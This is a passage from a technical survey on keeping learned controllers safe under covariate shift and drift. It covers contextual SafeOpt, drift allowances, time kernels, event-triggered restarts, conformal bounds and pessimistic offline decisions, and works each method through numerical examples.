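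Of the two settings the engineers tested, x = 1 is lost first, after the context has moved by 0.15 length scales, because its margin is smaller. The controller may use x = 0 until the context has moved by 0.26 length scales, and beyond 0.27 no setting is left. Taking more readings in the old context would not help much. Even if the engineers knew the margin of 1.2 at x = 0 exactly, the prediction in the new context would be 1.2ρ and the error bound 2√(1 − ρ²), so permission to use x = 0 would end at 0.39 length scales. For small moves, this error bound grows in proportion to Δ at the rate √2·B/ℓ, the steepest slope in c that the norm bound allows.

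Small changes in several context variables compound because their factors multiply. The controller may still use x = 0.5 when three variables have each moved by a tenth of their length scale, but not when four have.

The product form is a strong assumption. Under it, readings from a distant context have no influence, and a margin that does not depend on the context has no finite norm over any range of contexts. Engineers who expect part of the margin to stay the same can replace the context kernel k_c with w + (1 − w)k_c, where w is between 0 and 1, so that the similarity between two contexts never falls below w. With w = 0.98, the controller could use x = 0.5 in any context without a single reading there, but that permission would come entirely from the choice of w, not from the readings.

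### What readings from one context leave open

If the engineers leave the context out of the model, ρ is effectively always 1 and the bound does not widen when the context changes. The lower limit at x = 0.5 remains 0.16 in a heatwave and in a frost. Yet a function of norm 2 in the joint space can pass exactly through both readings and still have a margin of −0.99 at x = 0.5 once the context has moved by one length scale. Fiducioso and colleagues give a practical example of this failure. A tuner without a temperature input learns at +5 °C, and when the temperature drops to −5 °C, it applies an unsafe setting without any increase in its computed uncertainty.

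How cautious the controller should be after the context changes depends on ℓ, which cannot be estimated from readings that all share one context. For such readings, the context factor in every entry of the kernel matrix is 1 whatever ℓ is, so the likelihood is the same for every ℓ. An engineer who fits ℓ by maximum likelihood will typically get back the software's starting value. With ℓ = 10 °C, x = 0.5 stays permitted until the temperature has changed by 1.7 °C, and with ℓ = 30 °C, until it has changed by 5.2 °C. Choosing between these values after taking readings only at 5 °C means making an assumption about ℓ, and any safety claim should include that assumption.

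Two new readings could raise the lower limit at x = 0.5 above zero. At ρ = 0.9, suppose the engineers repeat the measurement at x = 0 and get 1.2 again. The lower limit rises from −0.30 to −0.07. If they also repeat the measurement at x = 1 and get 0.9 again, it rises to 0.14. Each new reading then has a weight of 0.55 in the prediction, and each old one a weight of 0.02. But the conservative rule permits neither measurement at ρ = 0.9, so the controller cannot take the readings it needs until somebody judges a setting safe on other grounds.

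### SafeOpt with a context

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) builds this requirement into a version of SafeOpt. In each round, the algorithm observes the context, computes the permitted set for that context alone, and chooses its next trial from that set. It can also handle several safety constraints, each with its own unknown function. The survey *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls this combination of contexts and safe exploration relatively straightforward, which is a fair description of the algorithm itself.

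The guarantee also assumes that every context that occurs has at least one setting known to satisfy all the constraints. Otherwise, an adversary could always pick a context about which too little is known. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe two ways to meet this assumption. Engineers can supply a safe starting setting for each context beforehand, or the algorithm can stop and ask an expert whenever the permitted set is empty. In the running example, the algorithm would have to ask after a move of 0.27 length scales. A machine that cannot stop, such as an aircraft in flight, needs the safe settings supplied beforehand.

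Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial violates a constraint in any context. The algorithm also approaches the best safely reachable setting for a context once that context has occurred often enough. Running a separate copy of SafeOpt for each context would be simpler, but each copy would have its own chance of failing, and no copy could use data from another's trials.

Under the joint guarantee, readings in one context raise β in all of them. Suppose we use Abbasi-Yadkori's bound in the running example and add ten readings, each in a context far from all the others. Each reading adds 4.6 to the log-determinant, so β rises from 6.28 to 10.0. The error bound at x = 0.5 in the original context then rises from 2.17 to 3.47, although the new readings provide no information about that point. SafeOpt limits this widening by keeping only the overlap of old and new intervals.

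Berkenkamp and colleagues take the factor β from Chowdhury and Gopalan. That factor requires a ridge parameter of at least 1, but Berkenkamp and colleagues set the parameter to the noise variance. When the noise is low, the resulting factor is too small to support the theorem. In the running example it is about 3.3, compared with 6.28 for Abbasi-Yadkori's factor. Using Abbasi-Yadkori's factor repairs the safety argument, which needs only a bound that holds for all settings, contexts and rounds at once.

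The experiment used a small commercial quadrotor flying a circle of radius 1 m. The algorithm tuned the position controller's time constant and damping ratio. The average deviation from the circle had to stay below 0.2 m and the angular velocity below 0.5 rad/s. After tuning at a speed of 1 m/s, Berkenkamp and colleagues made speed the context and had the algorithm repeatedly select the highest speed for which it had identified safe settings. It reached 1.8 m/s, above which the deviation would have exceeded its limit. The aggressive controller that tracked the circle well at 1 m/s became unsafe at higher speeds, where a gentler one did better.

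The length scale for speed was 0.25 m/s, so the increase from 1 to 1.8 m/s covered 3.2 length scales. If the context kernel was the Matérn kernel used in the paper's other experiments, the similarity between those two speeds was about 0.03, and the first data set alone could not have certified anything at the top speed. The algorithm reached that speed because it could choose its contexts and take readings at each intermediate speed. Nobody can choose the outdoor temperature, so when a cold front arrives overnight, the algorithm can't work through the intermediate temperatures in the same way.

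The flight is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. The practical version of the algorithm drops the slope limit, and Berkenkamp and colleagues report β = 2 for the first of their experiments. They say that a constant β roughly limits the failure probability per trial instead of over all trials. Safety also depends heavily on the choice of f. In an earlier test on the same vehicle, the only constraint was on tracking performance, and the algorithm chose increasingly aggressive settings until the quadrotor crashed. The bound limits errors in the modelled quantity, which in that test did not capture what makes a flight dangerous.

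### A winter of room heating

In the heating study, the environment alone set the context. Fiducioso and colleagues simulated a 25 m² room with weather measured in Zug, Switzerland, from October 2016 to March 2017. The cost combined warm-up time, overshoot, valve movement and energy use. They compared four methods with the fixed gains that Siemens used at the time:

| Method | median cost reduction over the season |
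|---|---|
| simple physical model with a standard tuning rule | 13% |
| Bayesian optimization without context or safety constraints | 24% |
| with temperature as context, no safety constraints | 28% |
| with temperature as context and safety constraints | 32% |

A model with an extra input needs more data, so the method without safety constraints performed very badly on some days at the start of the season. The safe version began with the existing gains and overtook all the others after ten days. In this case it could be cautious and still perform well because the best gains lay inside the region it could reach. Fiducioso and colleagues acknowledge that their search rule could do arbitrarily badly on other problems.

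At the end of the season, the permitted gains at −5 °C differed from those at +5 °C. The best gains rose sharply around −3 °C, where an automatic rule changes the temperature of the water in the radiators. This supports including the context but raises a doubt about the kernel. The study used a squared-exponential kernel for temperature, which excludes any function with a kink. The sharp rise does not prove the kernel wrong, because the best gains can jump while the cost and constraint functions change smoothly. But those functions could easily have a kink where the heating system switches rules, and the bound would then have no valid B.

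Two decisions in the study are worth copying. Fiducioso and colleagues fitted the length scales to trials with random safe gains on days with different temperatures, so the data contained information about ℓ, and then kept them fixed. They also used a fitted average level in the cost models but not in the constraint models. With a fitted level, a constraint model's predictions far from the data would return to a typical past value instead of zero, and an untried region may look safe.

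The safety claim is modest. The limits were set so that 97.5% of historical values counted as safe, so a violation affects only comfort and wear. The search used β = 2 because that value performed best in the simulations, so the paper's word "provably" does not apply to the version that ran. The published results show costs and permitted regions but not the number of constraint violations.

### Returning to a base distribution instead of a prior

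A controller can also cause covariate shift itself. A drone that has only landed slowly has no data on fast landings, though the same physics governs both. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) treats each proposed manoeuvre as a shift away from those already flown. Its method learns the unknown force on the vehicle, picks from a list the most aggressive trajectory it can certify as safe, flies it, adds the new data and repeats.

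The predictor is the solution of a game between an estimator and an adversary. The estimator chooses a probability distribution for the force in each state and tries to keep its loss small on the proposed trajectory. The adversary chooses the true distribution to make that loss large, but has to match certain averages of the training data. At the solution, the prediction is a base distribution multiplied by an exponential whose exponent contains

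(density of training states) / (density of states on the proposed trajectory).

Where the drone has rarely flown, this ratio is close to zero, the exponential is close to 1, and the prediction returns to the base distribution, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior. A neural network can supply the features inside the exponent, so the user doesn't have to choose a kernel for the force, but must choose the base distribution and estimate both densities from samples.

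Liu and colleagues state two error bounds. One limits the average squared error on the new trajectory and grows in proportion to W, the largest ratio of new to old density. The other limits the worst-case error at states within a distance d of the training data. It is a + (L + L̂)d, where L and L̂ limit the slopes of the true force and its estimate, and a is meant to cover the error at the training states. The controller needs the worst-case bound because the vehicle's deviation from its planned path depends on the largest force error along the way. But the published proof uses the average error over the training states instead of the largest, so a can be too small.

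Instead of either bound, the experiments use β times the largest predicted standard deviation on the trajectory, with β = 0.5 for a pendulum in wind and β = 1 for a landing drone. Even if the predicted normal distribution were exactly right, an interval of that width would contain the true force at a given state with a probability of only 38% for the pendulum and 68% for the drone. Both simulated systems still stayed within their safety limits as they moved from cautious to aggressive manoeuvres.

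In the drone simulation, the method achieved shorter landing times than Gaussian processes with squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the kernels being hard to tune and poorly suited to air flow near the ground. The simulated air flow was itself a type of neural network that produces kinks, which put the squared-exponential kernel at a disadvantage. Landing time also measures how aggressively a method lets the drone fly, not how often the true force lies within its error bound. The comparison supports using flexible models where no good kernel is known, but it does not show that their error bounds are more trustworthy.

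### Theory about the average error

A large body of statistical theory on covariate shift concerns the average, and it gives kernel ridge regression a surprisingly good report. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that training inputs come at random from one density and test inputs from another, and that the ratio of test to training density never exceeds a number W. With their ridge parameter converted and k(x, x) at most 1, their main theorem says that, with high probability, the squared error averaged over the test inputs is at most

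4λW‖f‖²/n + 80R²W · (ln n / n) · Σⱼ eⱼ/(eⱼ + λW/n).

The eⱼ are the eigenvalues of the kernel under the test density, and they fall quickly for smooth kernels. The first term comes from the ridge penalty and the second from noise. A well-chosen λ balances the two, and the result depends on W and n almost only through W/n. A density ratio of 8 therefore has about the same effect as losing seven eighths of the data. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/j², this ratio makes the error limit four times as large and halves the best λ.

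Ma and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a factor of ln n. So ordinary kernel ridge regression, with the right λ, is nearly optimal without any correction for the shift, and the user needs to know only W. This does not hold for the seemingly equivalent method of minimising the squared training error over all functions whose norm is at most that of f. When W grows as n^(2/3), the average error of this constrained method can stay above a positive constant, while that of ridge regression still falls as n^(−2/9). The constrained method favours a close fit where the training data are dense and may fit badly where they are rare. Ridge regression avoids this because its fitted function can have a much larger norm than f.

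These results concern rates, and the formula is of little use for computing a bound. For 1,000 readings, the theorem's failure probability is below 1% only if λ is at least about 157. With ‖f‖ = 2 and no shift, the first term is then 2.5, whereas predicting zero everywhere has an average squared error of at most 4.

The density ratio can easily have no upper limit. If the training inputs are normal with variance 0.9 and the test inputs are normal with variance 1, for example, the ratio grows without limit in the tails. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each squared training error by the density ratio at that input. A few rare readings may then dominate the fit, so Ma and colleagues cap the weights at a level that rises with √n. They prove that the capped version is again nearly optimal if the average squared ratio over the training inputs is finite and the kernel's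 eigenfunctions are bounded.

Two papers extend these results. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (Fan, Guo and Shi, 2025) removes the condition on the eigenfunctions and covers a family of methods that includes gradient descent with early stopping. The unweighted methods are again optimal when the ratios are bounded, but may not be when they are unbounded, in which case capped weights come arbitrarily close to the best rate. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computing time, which is proportional to n³ for exact kernel ridge regression. Building the predictor from bumps at a random subset of m inputs takes time proportional to m³ + m²n, and the paper proves that the known error rates still hold. In a common case, m needs to be only about √n·ln n.

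They tested this on four sets of motion-sensor recordings, training on one person and testing on another:

| Data set | error, unweighted | error, weighted | error, weighted with subset | training time, weighted / with subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR70+ | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1,785 s / 89 s |
| HARChildren | 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 809 s / 8 s |
| HHAR | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,034 s / 6.5 s |
| WISDM | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3,364 s / 10 s |

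Weighting cut the error by 38% to 51%, which seems to contradict the optimality of the unweighted method. Della Vecchia and colleagues offer two explanations. Even when f belongs to the RKHS, their guarantee for the unweighted fit has the same rate in n but depends more strongly on the largest density ratio. When f lies outside the RKHS, the two fits approach different functions. The unweighted fit approaches the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be arbitrarily bad for the test inputs. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) had shown this for exact kernel ridge regression. Nobody knows whether f is the same for two people who move differently, so part of the remaining error may not come from covariate shift.

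Importance weighting does not improve a pointwise bound. At a given input x, the squared ignorance term plus the noise variance is B²‖r‖² + R²‖w‖², and the weights w = (K + (R²/B²)I)⁻¹k(x) minimise this sum. These are ordinary ridge weights with λ = R²/B², which is 0.0025 in the running example. The same λ is best at every input, however rare that input was in training, because k(x) already gives more weight to the readings most similar to x.

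### Why a small average does not certify an action

A model with a small average error can still lead to unsafe decisions, because a controller may choose settings where the model is wrong. Suppose the true safety margin is −0.5 at all 1,000 candidate settings, and the model predicts it exactly at 990 of them but overestimates it by 1 at the other ten. Its mean squared error over the candidates is 0.01. But the model predicts a margin of 0.5 at those ten settings, so a controller that selects settings with positive predicted margins will always choose one of them, and every action it takes will be unsafe.

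The theory is consistent with this outcome. A controller that spreads its choices over ten of 1,000 settings has a density ratio of 100 relative to the original list, so the limit on its mean squared error is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which equals its actual error. If it always picks the same setting, the ratio is 1,000 and the limit is 10. On a continuous range, a single chosen setting has an infinite ratio, so there is no finite limit. The same is true when all the training data come from one context and the machine then operates in another, because the training density there is zero. In that case the pointwise bound is still finite, since the norm alone limits the error to B√k(x, x).

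A bound on the average error also gives a bound at a single setting if we assume that the error's slope is at most L. An error of size t at one setting then cannot vanish immediately, so it contributes to the average over a whole neighbourhood. For settings spread evenly from 0 to 3, a setting not too close to either end, L = 2 and a mean squared error of 0.01, this gives t ≤ 0.45. That is 4.5 times the root-mean-square error of 0.1, even with only one input. The factor grows with the number of inputs, because a neighbourhood of a given radius makes up a smaller share of the whole range.

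## When the function itself changes

The bounds for shifted inputs still assume that f stays the same. Once wear, a clogged filter or a new load changes f, the old readings no longer describe it. Because σ(x) does not change with f, the error bound can be narrow but wrong.

A large data set makes this worse. Suppose engineers took 100 readings at x = 0.5, giving a pointwise bound of 0.033 there, and wear then lowers the margin by 1. The prediction is now wrong by about thirty times the bound. One new reading moves the prediction by only about 0.01, because it is averaged with 100 old ones. The new reading also makes σ(x) even smaller.

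### An allowance for old readings

The simplest repair treats the change as an error in the old readings. Let f be the function as it is now, and suppose that the function measured by reading i differed from f at xᵢ by at most dᵢ. Then

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + bᵢ + εᵢ, with |bᵢ| ≤ dᵢ.

The weights carry bᵢ into the prediction in the same way as noise, so

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) + Σᵢ |hᵢ(x)| dᵢ.

Here η(x) can be any of the earlier bounds that do not use the measured values. The new term is the sensor-bias correction, with a separate limit for each reading. It holds regardless of what causes the drift, including wear from the controller's own actions.

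In the running example, the two weights at x = 0.5 add up to 1.13. Under the 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues, the lower limit on the margin is 0.16. A drift of 0.1 per reading reduces it to 0.05, and a drift of 0.2 to −0.06. If the engineers know that the margin changes by at most 0.01 a day, the controller may use x = 0.5 for 14 days after the measurements and x = 0 for 58 days.

A second repair is to take the old lower limit at x and subtract the largest possible change at x. For a change of 0.1, this gives 0.06 at x = 0.5, slightly better than 0.05. It requires a norm bound only for the old function. This helps if wear lowers the margin equally everywhere, because the change is then a constant, which has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel. But it requires all readings to come from the same state of the machine, whereas the first repair can account for each reading's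 age separately.

Once new readings are available, keeping old ones can widen the error bound. Suppose the engineers repeat both measurements and fit all four readings together. Without drift, the error bound at x = 0.5 falls from 1.02 to 0.95, but allowing for drift in the two old readings adds 0.57 times their drift allowance to the bound. If that allowance exceeds 0.14, deleting the old readings gives a narrower bound.

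The old readings contain no information about the dᵢ, which have to come from physics, maintenance records or experience with similar machines. An allowance that is too small fails without warning. If the engineers allow for 0.1 and the margin has fallen by 0.3, they compute a lower limit of 0.05 at x = 0.5, while the true margin may be −0.14.

### Time as an input

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) extends SafeOpt to allow for drift. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, multiplies the kernel for settings by a kernel for time, so readings count for less as they age. The formulas are the same as for a measured context, with the date in place of the temperature. In the running example, the controller would no longer be allowed to use x = 0.5 after 0.17 length scales of time without a new reading.

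Dates never recur, so nobody can supply a safe starting setting for each one, as SafeOpt with a context requires. TVSafeOpt needs safe settings only at the start. It carries them forward using a limit L(t) on how much the margin at any setting can change between step t and the next. It changes the first two steps of SafeOpt:

1. Before taking the overlap of the old and new intervals, widen the old one by L(t − 1) on both sides.
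2. Permit x′ if some previously permitted x has a lower limit ℓ(x) with ℓ(x) − Lₓ|x − x′| − L(t) ≥ 0, where Lₓ is the slope limit across settings.

With L = 0.01 a day, a setting whose lower limit is 0.16 stays in the permitted set for 15 days without a new reading. The second step subtracts L(t), which isn't needed for safety at time t, but it means a permitted setting also remains safe for one more step. Unlike SafeOpt's permitted set, this one can shrink. If it becomes empty, the algorithm stops, so a machine that must keep running needs a separate fallback.

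Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted setting is safe at every step. The theorem requires a norm bound over settings and time together, and correct values of L(t) and Lₓ. It uses β from Berkenkamp and colleagues, so it has the same problem with small ridge parameters, which Abbasi-Yadkori's factor would fix. The proof also requires the starting settings to have a margin of at least L(0), but the stated assumption requires only a positive margin.

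The method suits gradual drift better than sudden faults. With the time kernel exp(−(t − t′)²/(2s²)), a margin that drops by 1 between two consecutive steps has a norm of at least about s. In a test on gas compressors, s was 70 or 80 steps, so a norm bound of 2 would have ruled out any such drop.

That test simulated three compressors working in parallel. The algorithm chose the gas flow through each one to save power, while the total flow had to meet demand and each machine had to stay within its operating limits. Demand, operating limits and wear all changed over time. TVSafeOpt's permitted sets contained 73.9% fewer violations than those of SafeOpt, which had no time input, but they covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region. TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret was also 74.9% higher.

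In a simpler test, the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth, and the starting setting sometimes became unsafe. SafeOpt kept treating that setting as safe. TVSafeOpt dropped it, and its regret was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's because outdated readings did not distort its search. Forgetting old readings can therefore improve performance as well as safety, though it did not do so for the compressors.

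About a quarter of SafeOpt's violations remained in the compressor study, although the theorem allows none except with probability δ. This is probably because the experiments used a practical variant that omits the slope limits, which are hard to estimate. Li and colleagues describe this variant in their appendix on the experiments and list no values for the limits. If so, the results show what a time kernel does without the explicit drift allowance, but they do not test the theorem.

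### Restarting after a surprise

If changes are rare but abrupt, a controller can keep all its readings until one of them no longer fits. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, add such a test to SafeOpt. After each trial, their algorithm compares the reading y with the prediction and restarts if

|y − μ(x)| > a·(σ(x) + √λ), with a = √(2 ln(π²t²/(3δ))),

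where t counts the trials since the last restart and λ is the noise variance. (This form uses a common choice for constants that the paper leaves open.) The test relies on the Bayesian assumption that f is a draw from the Gaussian process. On a restart, the algorithm discards the old data except for the surprising reading, measures a backup controller and begins exploring again from there.

The safety argument divides time into periods in which f is constant and applies SafeOpt's theorem to each. It also assumes that the backup controller is safe in every condition, that the test detects every relevant change, and that the setting in use when a change happens does not cause a failure.

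The second assumption is demanding. In the running example with δ = 0.01, a is 4.0 for a third reading. At x = 0.5, the test then triggers a restart only if the reading differs from the prediction of 1.19 by more than 1.78, so it must be below −0.60 or above 2.97. A reading of −0.5 would show that the setting had become unsafe but would not trigger a restart. At x = 0, where σ(x) is smaller, a reading below 0.39 is enough. The test is therefore least sensitive at the uncertain settings that SafeOpt tends to choose.

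Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge this and use a tighter threshold in practice, with ¾ of the σ(x) term and ¼ of the noise term. In the example, this threshold triggers a restart at x = 0.5 for readings below 0.05. A tighter threshold also causes more false alarms, and each one makes the controller lose nearly all its data.

They tuned four gains of a small quadcopter flying a figure eight, in simulation and on hardware, with β = 2. After some rounds, they changed either the flight path or the gains of the inner controller that keeps the vehicle level. A new path in the same plane barely affected performance and caused no restart. A path with changes in altitude triggered a restart, after which the event-triggered version found better gains than SafeOpt.

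Changing the inner controller was more dangerous:

| Method | crashes in simulation | crashes on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, exploring throughout | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| SafeOpt, exploring only at the start | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| event-triggered SafeOpt | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The simulation clearly shows that it is dangerous to keep exploring with outdated data. The hardware result is weaker evidence, because a method that crashed in 20% of runs would still complete ten runs without a crash about 11% of the time. The minimum acceptable performance was also set relative to the backup controller's latest reading, so it could fall after a change. A claim that the system stays within a fixed physical limit would need a fixed threshold.

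Even a perfect test needs at least one trial after the change, and the algorithm does not guarantee that this trial is safe. The test also checks only the setting in use, so if a machine runs at x = 0 for months while the margin at x = 0.5 falls, no reading will show the drop. Slow drift can escape detection too, because each new reading pulls the prediction towards the new function before the difference grows large enough to detect. A drift allowance covers slow drift, but the engineers must make it large enough to include changes the test would miss.

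A system can reduce the delay by becoming more cautious before the change arrives. The method in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) forecasts traffic conditions in a simulated motorway merge and tightens the limits on actions if the forecast change is larger than those the driving policy recovered from in training. It reduced violations mainly in the short periods around a change in traffic, and it cannot help with a fault that has no warning signs.

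### Adjusting caution from observed violations

Another approach drops the assumptions about f and sets β using feedback. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) does this with an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP. Conformal prediction methods set the width of an error bound from errors on earlier cases, and the online version updates the width after every new case.

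SAFE-BOCP aims to keep the share of unsafe trials at or below a rate α over a planned number of trials T. It keeps a running score e and updates it after each trial by

e ← e + η(v − a),

where v is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is a target slightly below α. The next β is the value for which a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability e. If e is zero or negative, β is zero. If e reaches 1, β is infinite and the algorithm may use only the settings known to be safe at the start.

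With T = 100, α = 0.1, η = 1 and an initial score of zero, the formula for the target gives a = 0.08. Since β starts at zero, the algorithm uses the prediction alone, and in the running example it would accept x = 3. If that trial is unsafe, e rises to 0.92 and β to 1.75, which rules out x = 3 but still permits x = 0.5. A second unsafe trial raises e above 1, and the algorithm must then stay with its starting settings for 11 trials before it may explore again.

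The proof relies only on this mechanism. The score can exceed 1 by at most one update, which limits the number of unsafe trials to Tα. If safety readings are noise-free, the limit always holds, and the proof doesn't require a norm bound or a correct kernel. Zhang and colleagues state the result for a fixed f, but the argument also works if f changes, provided the starting settings remain safe. For noisy readings, a second version adds a safety margin to the feedback, and the limit then holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

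The guarantee permits ten unsafe trials out of 100, however bad each one is. The first two can come at the start. Longer unsafe runs are possible later, because every safe trial lowers the score. After 50 safe trials in the example, the score is about −4. If f then changes, six trials in a row can be unsafe before the algorithm has to return to its starting settings. That may be acceptable if an unsafe trial means a cold room for one day, but a quadcopter may be destroyed by the first violation. SafeOpt aims to avoid every violation, but its theorem needs a valid B, so the two guarantees are not interchangeable.

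### Conformal prediction and the kernel guarantee

The conformal guarantee differs most clearly from the kernel one in split conformal prediction, the basic offline method. An engineer fits any predictor and records its error on each of K calibration cases that the fit did not use. The bound C is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors, so it is at most C with probability at least 1 − δ.

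This method needs no kernel, norm bound or noise scale, but it needs at least 99 calibration cases to give a finite bound at δ = 0.01. With two cases, the highest confidence level that gives a finite bound is 67%. If the predictor's target is a noisy reading, the bound applies to the next reading rather than to f itself.

| | uniform kernel bound | split conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| assumption about f | norm at most B under the chosen kernel | none |
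| assumption about inputs | none for bounds that allow adaptive inputs | new and calibration cases come from the same distribution |
| what the probability covers | all inputs at once | one new case, averaged over possible cases |
| new inputs, same f | stays valid and widens | can fail without widening |
| changed f | can fail without widening | can fail without widening |

The controller's own choices can also break the conformal guarantee. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay at or above zero. In the model, x changes at a rate equal to the input u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the input moves x in the opposite direction.

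During calibration, the controller always applies the same negative input. This moves x away from the boundary, and every run is safe. The engineers then compute a margin r that covers the model's error in most of these runs and build a safety filter with it. At the boundary, the filter requires u ≥ r. According to the model, this pushes the state inwards, but it actually pushes the state outwards. The model's error there is at least 2r, so a larger margin doesn't help.

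The system did not change in this example. A kernel bound on the model's error as a function of x and u would be wide for positive inputs, because nobody had tried any. If B were valid and the bound were wide enough at those inputs, the filter would not have relied on them.

### Assuming a size for the shift

Conformal methods can still give valid bounds after a shift if the size of the shift has a known limit. Suppose the shift increases each error by at most e, except in a fraction p of cases, where the error may be arbitrarily large. An engineer can then replace the (1 − δ)-quantile of the errors with the (1 − δ + p)-quantile and add e. With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.02, the engineer would use the 97% quantile. If p reaches δ, no finite bound is possible. The number e plays the same role as the drift allowance dᵢ, and neither can be determined from the calibration data.

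*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of robust conformal prediction to plan a robot's path among moving agents. The method assumes that the agents' behavior depends on an observable quantity, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial trajectories for the value the robot currently observes, and the planner uses them as calibration data. The assumed shift then has to cover only the difference between the artificial and real trajectories, which keeps the bound narrower. In simulation, the method kept its coverage under several kinds of shift, while an earlier planner with fixed calibration data had more safety violations.

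The guarantee still depends on an assumed distance between the generator and reality. If behaviour changes for a reason that traffic density does not reflect, the generator produces trajectories for the wrong conditions, and the true distance may exceed the assumed one. The conformal guarantee can then fail, much as a kernel-based bound can when its kernel omits a context variable.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit the shift that the controller causes. They update the controller in rounds, collect new calibration runs under each version, and restrict how much the next version may differ. They set this restriction by calculating how strongly the system's trajectories respond to a change in the margin. The new margin includes the largest increase in model error that this response could cause. The method covers only shifts caused by the update, so an outside change such as wear would need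 a separate allowance.

### An experiment with unseen regions and a wrong model

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, measured how conformal coverage falls when the assumption of equal distributions fails. To support decisions such as choosing a portfolio, one model predicted a whole probability distribution for each task from side information, and a second predicted a radius around it. After conformal calibration, the true distribution was supposed to lie within this radius in 95% of tasks.

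The test had 1,000 tasks in each of four conditions. In the first, called interpolation, the side information lay within the range covered by training. In two others, it lay in unseen regions, one low and one high, for which Guo gives no numerical boundaries. In the fourth, the predictive model was deliberately wrong. The table also shows a simpler method that ignored the side information and used the observed sample as its predicted distribution:

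| Method | interpolation | unseen low | unseen high | wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with side information | 94.7% | 91.0% | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| with side information and a safety margin | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 33.2% |
| without side information | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 68.9% |

Calibration worked where the new tasks resembled the old ones. Almost a quarter of the true distributions lay outside the radius in the unseen high region, and about four fifths did when the model was wrong. The more complex predictor was less reliable than the simple one in every unfamiliar condition, and its decisions were slightly worse on average. The safety margin restored coverage in the unseen regions but helped little when the model was wrong.

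These percentages are approximate because Guo used a numerical stand-in for the distance between distributions. In ten cases from a separate check, the stand-in differed from the exact distance by 25% on average. The experiment also did not test a kernel bound. In theory, a kernel bound with a valid B would widen in the unseen regions, but with the wrong kernel it would be as vulnerable to error as the conformal radius was with the wrong model.

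A second experiment followed one sequence of 1,500 observations through abrupt and gradual changes, again with a target coverage of 95%. A fixed conformal radius covered the truth 59.3% of the time, and its coverage never recovered after the abrupt change. An adaptive rule, which widened the radius after misses, covered the truth 94.9% of the time and took 123 observations to recover. A rule that gave recent observations more weight covered it 94.7% of the time and took 292 observations to recover.

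The adaptive rule missed 77 times in total, close to the 75 that a 95% target allows, so the long recovery does not show in the overall rate. Rahaman and colleagues make the same objection to adaptive conformal methods in general, which guarantee an average over time but not safety at each moment. With one reading a day, as in the heating example, a recovery of 123 observations would take four months.

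## Pessimism in policies and reward models learned from fixed data

Drift allowances, restarts and conformal updates all need new readings, which are often unavailable. Engineers may have only a log of past operation, or a company may have only a file of human judgements. They then have to derive a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, from that data alone. The search for a good policy itself causes covariate shift, because it favours actions with high predicted values. A predicted value can be high because the action is good or because the estimate is wrong. Large errors are most common where data are scarce, so the search tends to move away from the data.

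### How a search finds the errors

Suppose that f is a reward to be maximised. Keep the running example's kernel and B = 2, but use a noisier sensor with R = 0.5 and set λ = 0.25. The log contains 100 readings at x = 0 that average 1.0 and a single reading of 1.5 at x = 3. The two settings are so dissimilar that neither affects the prediction at the other. With δ = 0.01 split between them, the pointwise bound gives:

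| Setting | readings | prediction | error at most | reward at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| x = 3 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.78 | −0.58 |

A search for the highest prediction picks x = 3. A search for the highest lower limit picks x = 0.

The first search often picks a poor setting when there are many options. If the true rewards are 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 3, and the noise is normal, it picks the worse setting in about 7% of data sets. With 50 poor settings, all dissimilar and each measured once, it picks one of them in about 97%. The prediction for each poor setting is too low on average, because the ridge penalty pulls it towards zero. But the highest of the 50 predictions averages about 1.3, far above the true 0.5. A search that subtracts the error bound from each prediction almost never makes this mistake.

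Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect "spurious correlation": the choice and the error depend on the same noise. They prove that subtracting a valid error bound removes it. For a single decision the proof takes one line. Let â be the action with the largest μ(a) − η(a). If the bound holds at every action, then for any other action a,

f(â) ≥ μ(â) − η(â) ≥ μ(a) − η(a) ≥ f(a) − 2η(a).

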